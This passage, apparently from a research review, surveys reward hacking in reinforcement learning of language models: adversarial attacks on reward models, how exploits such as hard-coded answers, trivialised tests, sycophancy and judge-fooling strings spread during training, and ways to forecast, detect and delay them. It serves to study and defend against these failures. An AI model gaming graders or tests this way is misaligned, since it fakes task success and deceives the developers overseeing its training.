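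| Target reward model | Adv-RM attacker | Overoptimised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained for the experiment | 100% | 1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

The attacker found serious flaws in all four reward models. The Skywork model rewarded responses that just repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the largest model gave high scores to text without punctuation. But the overoptimised policy in the first row often wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. In that experiment, ordinary training rarely led to failures as bad as those the attacker found.

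The two objectives explain much of the difference. With λ = 10, lowering the second model's score by one point is worth ten times as much to the attacker as raising the target's score by one point. An ordinary policy gains nothing when the two reward models disagree. The attacker also tends to miss outputs that both models overrate, because it earns little for them, but ordinary training could exploit them.

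### Gibberish that training may never write

A search can go even further from normal text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained an attacking policy and scrambled its output in a fixed way before the reward model scored it. In one version, they replaced each token with another from the same vocabulary, which turned fluent writing into gibberish. RL therefore searched among texts that a language model would almost never produce.

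The target was the reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. It gave the trained attacker's gibberish an average score of 43.8, compared with 17.5 for GPT-5's answers, and all 800 attacks scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Sequences of random tokens averaged −3.4, so the reward model overrated the particular patterns RL had found rather than gibberish in general.

This proves that the flaw exists, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a policy trained without the scrambling step would find it. Such a policy starts from fluent text and would have to move through mixtures of fluent text and gibberish that may score badly. They also trained without a KL penalty. Suppose that producing the gibberish adds 5 nats of KL divergence per token over 2,000 tokens. With a small penalty weight of β = 0.01, the penalty would be 100 points, far more than the attack's 26-point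 lead over GPT-5. A developer would still have reason to fix the flaw if people could submit their own text to the reward model.

### Repairing what the search finds

Fixing the failures an attacker finds may protect a later training run, even if that run would have failed in a different way. Bukharin and colleagues tested this by adding about 1,000 pairs to the reward model's training data. In each pair, the rejected response was a successful attack and the preferred one was an above-average response from the starting policy. They retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

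In later RL runs, policies stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary reward models. Their best performance improved only slightly, so the main benefit was to delay the decline. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. A simpler method compares responses with random ones from other prompts and needs no search. It was a strong baseline, though less stable, so some of the benefit may come from showing the reward model any clearly bad text.

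Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) separated the value of the attacks from that of a detector in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained a policy called the Hacker to earn high proxy reward without being caught by a classifier called the Auditor. The Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a response is genuinely good. In the real RL run, they multiplied the reward by the square or cube of that probability.

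The next table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means hard-coding answers or altering tests.

| Reward used in training | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
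| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Retraining on the Hacker's outputs removed 73% of the sycophancy that RL had added, but only 46% of the gaming. The Auditor removed 93% of the sycophancy and 73% of the gaming. The search therefore reduced hacking in full training runs, but the policy still learned much of the gaming after retraining. Beigi and colleagues suggest that a policy can eventually get around a single repair.

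The researchers measured success on the same three exploits they had chosen in advance, so the results provide little evidence about exploits that nobody expected. Protection also transferred unevenly between exploits. An Auditor trained on sycophancy worked well against excessive length, but reduced gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, also found that robustness to one kind of attack transfers unevenly to others. They treated reward models and search engines' retrievers and rerankers as one family of text scorers, and attacked them with typing errors, word swaps and inserted sentences. Training against word swaps did not reliably protect a model against insertions. Combining several kinds of adversarial training gave the broadest protection. On reward models, it cut the success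 rate of gradient-guided token swaps from 95% to 65%, but it cut the success rate of swaps proposed by a language model only from 99% to 97%.

Policies trained with the combined reward models stayed closer to the starting policy. With the weaker of two KL penalties, a language model judge preferred their answers in 46% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 43%, with the rest tied. This difference is statistically significant but small. The experiment did not track a gold reward during training, and a policy may also stay closer to its starting point because its reward model gives weaker incentives. The evidence that robustness reduced hacking is therefore weaker than in the experiments by Beigi and colleagues, who counted exploits directly.

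### When a search finds nothing

Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their attack no longer worked. Research on Go shows why an attack's failure is weak evidence of safety. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the earlier strategy.

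The size of the search matters too. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits with 256 candidates in each, or about 131,000 candidates per attack. They found that smaller budgets made the same models look more robust than they were.

A failed search is more reassuring when the search would probably have found an exploit if one existed. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a grader has a serious exploit. If the search would find such an exploit 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 9%. If it would find one only 20% of the time, the chance is still 44%. A tester can estimate the success rate by planting known exploits and counting how many the search finds, although real exploits may be harder to find than planted ones.

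Searches for exploits in AI agent environments usually find some. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three frontier models, asked to hack 1,860 tasks without seeing the graders' code, found exploits in 409 of them. Blocking one exploit often left others open. An earlier audit found that 323 of 1,968 tasks were hackable, according to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026). Both audits relied on language model judges with some human checking, so a few of the exploits may not be real.

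Audits before training do not find everything. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that the model's developers checked their environments before an RL run, then merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during it. Some fixes were for environments that leaked the answer, for example through hidden test names or code history. Others repaired broken tasks, so not all 305 were for exploits that the earlier checks had missed.

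### How close to training must the search be?

When an adversarial search finds an output and someone confirms that it is bad, this proves that the failure exists. There is much less evidence that training will find the same failure, and the best of it comes from searches that closely copy training.

Of these attackers, the Hacker most closely copies the real training run. It starts from the same policy, earns the same proxy reward and has a KL penalty, with only a bonus for avoiding detection added. When Beigi and colleagues trained it on all three kinds of task, it reached 69% sycophancy and 60% gaming, compared with 72% and 61% for ordinary RL. The Adv-RM attacker, which has a very different reward, found failures that an overoptimised policy seldom showed.

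Tiwari and colleagues recommend a trial run of the training itself before using a grader. This is the search most like the real training, and it would have exposed the Qwen grader's weakness within 100 steps. But a short trial can miss an exploit that appears later, and a trial as long as the real run amounts to doing the training rather than predicting its result.

The number of steps an attacker needs to reach an exploit is also a poor guide to how long ordinary training would take to reach it. That number depends on the attacker's own reward and starting point, and the search is designed to reach an exploit quickly.

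## Does the starting rate of an exploit predict when training will spread it?

To forecast when an exploit will spread, a developer needs to know how often the starting policy produces it and how quickly training will make it more common. Methods for measuring rare behaviours can estimate the starting rate. The growth rate is harder to estimate because it depends on the training algorithm, the prompts and everything else that earns reward.

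### Odds that multiply

The simplest growth model assumes that every update multiplies the exploit's odds by the same factor, e^g. If the starting odds are o₀, the odds after t updates are o₀ · e^(gt), and the exploit makes up half of all outputs after

t = ln(1/o₀) / g

updates. A KL-penalised policy follows this model if 1/β rises by the same amount at every update, because the odds of a top-scoring exploit grow exponentially with 1/β.

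If the odds of an exploit grow by 10% per update, one that starts at a probability of one in 1,000 reaches half of all outputs after about 72 updates, and one that starts at one in a million takes about 145. A tenfold error in the starting probability shifts the forecast by only 24 updates. An error in the growth rate matters more. If the odds grow by 20% per update, the one-in-a-million exploit takes only 76 updates, almost the same as the one-in-1,000 exploit at 10%.

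Real algorithms need not work like this. Under plain policy gradient, as in the earlier example with two outputs, an exploit's growth rate is proportional to its own probability. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a law for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) that lies between the two. If p is the share of outputs that a consistent grader rewards and η is the learning rate, then

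rate of change of p = η · p^(3/2) · (1 − p)^(3/2).

GRPO's normalisation gives rare successes extra weight. Rad and colleagues state the law for correct answers, but it also applies to an exploit if the grader rewards nothing else.

| Growth law | Time for a one-in-a-million exploit, relative to a one-in-1,000 exploit |
|---|---|
| Odds multiply by a constant factor | 2 times |
| GRPO, by Rad and colleagues' law | 32 times |
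| Plain policy gradient | about 1,000 times |

All three laws give the exploit a single probability, although a real model may use it often on some prompts and never on others. In one experiment, though, a single probability governed a model's behaviour on every prompt. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, fine-tuned a small Gemma model to respond as either "Alice", who answers only questions marked A, or "Bob", who answers only questions marked B. RL on A questions alone made the model respond as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero. The researchers also prove that if two such characters earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common grows faster. However, they built this model to have exactly two characters, so a naturally trained model may behave less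 simply.

### An exploit that no run has sampled yet

The growth laws treat probability as a smooth quantity, but training can only reward an exploit that the policy samples. The constant-factor model predicts that a one-in-a-million exploit will take over after 145 updates. If each update uses 256 outputs, a run has drawn about 37,000 outputs by then. The chance that they include the exploit at least once is 3.6%, so in the other 96% of runs there has been no exploit to reinforce.

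GRPO can learn only from a group in which some outputs earn more reward than others. In a simplified model with one correct and one incorrect response, *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the policy does not change until the first such group, and that the wait for that group follows a geometric distribution. With 16 outputs per group, the average wait is 63 groups for a one-in-1,000 behaviour and 62,500 groups for a one-in-a-million behaviour. The standard deviation of the wait is about as large as its average, so two runs with the same setup can discover the same exploit at very different times.

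A rare behaviour can also disappear before training spreads it. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that an output training doesn't sample gets no update of its own and loses probability as other outputs gain it.

One success is usually not enough either. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch in a puzzle world where they knew the right action exactly. When that action was rare, each run learned it everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether a run would learn it was the expected number of groups of attempts in which the action would win, calculated before training. A run had even odds of learning the action when that number was about 35. The same count worked for groups of 4 to 256 attempts and for models from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters, though the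 learning rate and other settings moved the threshold.

If 35 also applied to an exploit in a run with 16 groups of 16 outputs per update, a one-in-1,000 exploit would reach even odds after about 140 updates, and a one-in-a-million exploit after about 137,000. A forecast for an exploit that rare should therefore include both a date and the probability that it never takes off.

### Hidden words in forest stories

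*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the RL tools company Prime Intellect, uses a deliberately simple setting to measure how an exploit's starting frequency affects when it begins to spread. A Llama model with one billion parameters writes text, and part of its reward depends on a hidden word that the prompt never mentions. Checking for the word takes no judgement, so it is clear when the model uses the exploit.

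In one set of runs, the prompt was a request for a story about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word. The last column of the table shows the average growth in the rewarded word's odds, calculated from the published figures.

| Hidden word | Stories with the word at the start | Steps until half had it | Growth in odds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 7% |
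| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 14% |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 13% |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 26% |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 25% |

Rarer words took longer to spread, so the starting frequency helped predict when a word would spread. But the odds of rarer words also grew more slowly, which the constant-factor model doesn't predict. Some of this slower growth may come from the words themselves. Prime Intellect found that rewarding "Tuesday" changed the kind of story, with more iron, rivers and swords, whereas a copper key fits easily into an ordinary forest tale.

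The lowest frequencies are also uncertain. They match counts of one, two and three in 640 stories, and a single occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The order of the three rarest words could therefore be partly due to chance.

Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe. The runs support this down to a rate of about one in 640, but none included a word so rare that training might never sample it. With 128 outputs per step, "Tuesday" would appear about once every five steps, while a one-in-a-million word would have had a 1.3% chance of appearing at all in 100 steps.

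The rest of the reward also affected when the exploit spread. In another set of runs, the hidden word was "silver" and the visible task was to satisfy a list of writing rules. The prompt and hidden reward stayed the same while the scoring of the visible task varied. "Silver" reached half of all outputs at step 38 when the model had to satisfy every rule to earn any visible reward, which it almost never managed. It took until step 47 when only the easiest rule counted, and until step 77 when the score was an average over seven rules that the model could gradually improve on. When every output gets the same visible score, only the hidden word can raise one above the group's average. Even an exact measurement of the word's starting frequency would not have predicted this twofold difference.

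### Which loophole comes first

A learned judge accepts some worthless answers more readily than others, so an exploit's frequency does not show how often training will reward it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine two measurements that a tester can make before training. *Propensity* is the share of the starting policy's outputs that use a given exploit. The *false-positive rate* is how often the judge accepts that exploit as a correct answer. With N outputs per step, the *exposure*,

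N × propensity × false-positive rate,

is the number of rewarded exploits to expect in each step.

The policy was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that solved mathematics problems, and a language model judge compared its answers with a reference. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 families of worthless answers, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct. At first, only 19 of 174,760 outputs were answers of this kind. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers after replacing some of them with exploits. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these doses across three versions of the policy so that every family received each dose. Because the doses did not depend on the judge, the researchers could separate the effect of propensity from that of the false-positive rate.

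The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps with seven judges. Three of the runs had no planted exploits. The researchers counted an exploit as having taken hold when its share of test outputs rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. Exploits took hold in 12 runs. The first exploit to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in six and the highest propensity in two.

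Planted exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in those runs, far more than a developer would expect to find by accident. Six further runs therefore used only two exploits, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The two were chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors predicted different exploits, and exposure predicted the right one in all six runs. The researchers had also recorded a forecast range of steps for each onset. All six onsets fell within their ranges, but the ranges were wide, such as steps 44 to 153, and every onset came earlier than the central forecast.

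In the main runs, the time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so halving the exposure roughly doubled the wait. This is a much stronger dependence than a logarithmic one. The low threshold helps explain it. Measurement ends when the exploit rate has risen by five points, while the exploit is still fairly rare and is rewarded at one to three times its initial rate, so most of the measured time is the search phase. Each winning exploit received between 234 and 804 rewards before taking hold. Extrapolating the fitted line to the policy's natural exploit rate puts onset after more than 10,000 steps, far outside the range of the data.

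Exposure doesn't account for how much each reward is worth. Exploits took hold only on hard problems, where the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of the early outputs. On easy problems, these judges accepted 61% to 67%, so a rewarded exploit scored only a little above its group's average. Some exploits on easy problems stayed rare at an exposure of 9.4, while one on hard problems took hold at 1.92. A score that subtracts the judge's average acceptance rate from the false-positive rate better separated the exploits that took hold from those that stayed rare.

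The forecast also covers only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two planted exploits, the second displaced the first, although its starting exposure was only 0.9 to 1.5. Once the first exploit fills most groups, the average reward rises to the rate at which the judge accepts it. An exploit that the judge accepts more often can beat that average if the policy still samples it.

### A simulator fitted to small runs

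*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) simulates how an exploit spreads from prompt to prompt instead of looking for one number that predicts onset. It forecasts a distribution for the first step at which at least half of the outputs use the exploit, because identical runs can reach that point at different times.

The data cover 325 GRPO runs on programming problems, with over 19.3 million outputs from Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs use 33 *recipes*, each a combination of starting model, prompt order and training settings such as the learning rate. In most runs, the model could define its own test function and pass by making the test trivial. In the rest, it could pass by hard-coding the answers to example tests shown in the prompt.

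SimHack doesn't represent the model's weights. For each prompt it stores the probabilities of three kinds of output: correct, hacking and other. It estimates the starting probabilities by sampling the model before RL. Each simulated step then works as follows:

1. Take the prompts that the recipe schedules for this step, and draw the number of outputs of each kind at random from the current probabilities.
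2. Convert each output's reward to a normalised score, as GRPO does.
3. Use these scores to change the log-odds of correct and hacking outputs on every prompt, including prompts that were not in the step.

If Δ is the total change so far in the log-odds of one behaviour on one prompt, the update is

new Δ = Δ + s · (running average of A · Δ + b),

where s follows the learning rate. A and b depend on the outputs just sampled. To calculate them, SimHack fits two sets of vectors, one for how strongly each behaviour on each prompt influences others and one for how strongly others influence it. If A is zero and b stays constant, the log-odds rise steadily and the odds multiply by a constant factor, as in the simple growth model. SimHack in effect learns how that factor changes with the prompts and with chance.

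For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with one recipe. They then forecast eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model, simulating each 100 times, and compared the forecasts with ten real runs per recipe. As a baseline, they used half of those real runs to predict the other half and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

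| Forecast | Error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes | Loss for the early-onset forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 | 0.079 |
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 | 0.083 |

Five real runs predicted onset less accurately than SimHack did because onset varies so much between repeats. Even a forecast equal to the median of all ten runs would miss the held-out five by about 12%, roughly half the error of a forecast from the other five. SimHack's error is about the same size, so this test could hardly have detected a better forecast.

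The average includes one easy case, the recipe with the lowest learning rate. Both methods have an error of exactly zero on it, probably because none of its runs reached onset, in which case the study records the last step. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

The last column matters more to a developer who wants to stop training safely. It scores forecasts of the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, and penalises forecasts more for being too late than too early. On this score, SimHack was hardly better than five real runs, and it did better on only four of the seven remaining recipes.

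The simulator also reproduced the direction of the resulting change when Deng and colleagues varied model size, prompt order, learning rate or outputs per prompt, one at a time. More outputs per prompt could make onset earlier, as expected if discovering the exploit is partly luck. The simulated curves did not match the real ones in every setting.

Ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. Estimating the starting probabilities took about a million outputs (1,024 for each of 992 problems), 17 times as many as an average run in the dataset generates. A developer needs to make this estimate only once per starting model, and the simulations take very little compute.

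Deng and colleagues then designed several orders for the training prompts by hand to delay hacking, and trained on the four that did best in the simulator. Real onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, and the share of honest correct answers before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Across all eight orders, simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79. They did not train on the other hand-designed orders, so some of the delay may be due to the hand design rather than the selection by simulator. Starting with easy prompts, a common practice, led to earlier onset than many other orders. The researchers suggest that this leaves the hard prompts until late in training, when few correct answers compete with the exploit.

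### When the rarer exploit wins

Deng and colleagues found that a policy with a higher starting rate of hacking could take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. The growth model allows both this result and the seemingly conflicting results from Prime Intellect and from Lyu and colleagues. Suppose policy A starts with the exploit in 1% of outputs and its odds grow by 5% per step, while policy B starts at 0.1% and its odds grow by 15%. The exploit reaches half of A's outputs after 94 steps and half of B's after 49.

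The studies differ in what they held constant. Prime Intellect changed the hidden word but kept the model, the story prompt and the training settings. Lyu and colleagues compared exploits competing within the same run, with the same learning rate and prompts. In both cases much of the growth rate was shared, so the starting rate accounted for more of the difference in when exploits spread. Deng and colleagues compared different policies and recipes, whose growth rates varied widely. Even so, their simulator needs the exploit's starting rate on every prompt to make its forecast.

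An average starting rate also doesn't show which prompts the exploit occurs on. A rate of 1% could mean that the policy hacks 1% of the time on every prompt, or half the time on 2% of prompts. In the second case, training rewards the exploit from the beginning if those prompts come first, but has almost no hacks to reinforce until it reaches them if they come last. SimHack can rank prompts by how much rewarding a hack on each one increases hacking on others. In its top example, the policy had hard-coded three answers to a grid-colouring problem and returned zero for everything else. Such clear hard-coding was much rarer at the start than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, yet it came to dominate training.

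Models also differ in how readily a habit spreads. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, used programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly under RL, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The group then fine-tuned other models on some kinds of exploit and tested them on the rest. GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B both found about 35% of the new exploits when asked to hack, but when not asked, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in under 5%. Measuring either model's starting rate once would not have revealed this difference.

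All these forecasts require a known exploit and a detector for it. If SimHack's detector misses a new kind of hack, the simulator records it as an ordinary output, so it cannot forecast the hack's spread. Lyu and colleagues likewise warn that larger policies may find exploits outside their 14 families. Most of the RL evidence comes from models with at most four billion parameters.

SimHack also needs reference runs from the same environment. It fits separate vectors for each prompt, so it does not cover prompts outside the reference runs or exploits that the smaller model cannot carry out. By the time a developer has the necessary runs, a model has already learned the exploit, and repairing the grader would often be the better response. Deng and colleagues intend the method for environments too complex for developers to close every loophole.

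### Marking the onset

A forecast of when an exploit will spread depends on how onset is defined. Lyu and colleagues defined onset as a rise of five percentage points, and Deng and colleagues defined it as the exploit appearing in half of all outputs, so their step counts are not comparable. Outside a controlled experiment, developers may also struggle to tell whether a score is rising because the work is better or because the judge is flawed.

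*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment called CHERRL. One judge scores each answer against a rubric, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers track the first judge's score separately.

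They mark onset as the first step at which the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring answers that have the rewarded feature are both above their thresholds. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds and report the most common onset step and the full range. Six of eight settings led to hacking in a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Task and rewarded feature | Onset | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio with success |
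|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| Following instructions, output format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Following instructions, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Health advice, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Health advice, certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Health advice, blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |

The threshold mattered most for the output format, where changing it could move the onset by up to 142 steps. The model could produce this format only 66% of the time when directly asked for it, so the exploit spread slowly after its discovery. When an exploit spreads quickly, different thresholds give almost the same onset.

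The odds ratio in the last column is above 1 when the rewarded feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. Within each task, features with a higher ratio took over earlier, probably because the ordinary reward reinforced them too. This ratio might help to predict growth rates, but Wang and colleagues measured it over the first 60 steps of training, and the earliest onset came soon after, at step 68.

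No hacking appeared in the other two settings. Wang and colleagues suggest that the features were too rare and that longer training might have found them. A study of when hacking starts has to treat such runs as unfinished, because leaving them out would make hacking seem to start earlier than it does.

### Measuring again during training

A developer can estimate the growth rate by measuring how often the exploit appears at two checkpoints. Suppose it appears in 0.1% of outputs at step 100 and 0.3% at step 120. If the odds keep growing at that rate, it will reach half of all outputs at about step 226. With 10,000 outputs sampled at each checkpoint, the exploit would appear about 10 times in the first sample and 30 in the second, and sampling error alone would widen the forecast to between about step 185 and step 420. More checkpoints would narrow the range and show whether growth is speeding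 up.

Checkpoints also have to be close together. In Prime Intellect's runs, "silver" rose from near zero to about half of outputs in roughly 20 steps, so an evaluation every 50 steps could have missed the entire rise. The variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the takeover, which is too late for a warning, because the variance of any yes-or-no reward is highest when half the outputs earn it.

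Rare-event estimates could extend the measurements to exploits that are too rare to sample. To test this, EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS 20B on exploitative solutions that contained no reasoning, then had the copy write reasoning. The researchers used the opening words to start the reasoning of the model under test, and corrected for how unlikely that model was to write those words itself.

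At the early checkpoints, the method's estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. At the first checkpoint, it estimated a rate of three in a billion, while plain sampling gave about three in 10,000. Most early exploits came after reasoning that never mentioned cheating, so openings about cheating did not reproduce the reasoning that usually led to an exploit.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Over the first few checkpoints, it correctly separated the exploits whose rate later exceeded 10% from those whose rate did not. However, eight of the ten exploits that did not exceed 10% came from a control model trained on ordinary coding and mathematics data, so the test mostly distinguished a model trained to exploit from one that was not. Training also used fine-tuning rather than RL, so the test did not include the role of chance in whether a model discovers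 an exploit.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for an earlier signal in real RL runs. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on programming problems with three known ways to fool the tests. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same hacked solutions and asked whether each one was correct, whether the tests would accept it and how it might fool them. Their score is the share of solutions for which other language models judged all three answers strong.

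The score passed 0.35 at about step 124, and hacking reached a sustained 25% at about step 164. The researchers do not present 0.35 as a tested alarm level, so the 40-step lead may differ in another set-up. A comparison of checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time is stronger evidence. Twenty steps later, those with low scores hacked 5% of the time and those with high scores 37%. The exploit's rate at the earlier checkpoints could not have separated these two groups so well.

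Beigi and colleagues also took a model that already hacked 40% of the time and switched it to a correct reward. Hacking fell to 3%, but the score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 from the original start. This may be partly because hacking was already at 3% at the second start. Still, if a developer repairs a grader partway through training, a low exploit rate may not mean that the policy has returned to its original state.
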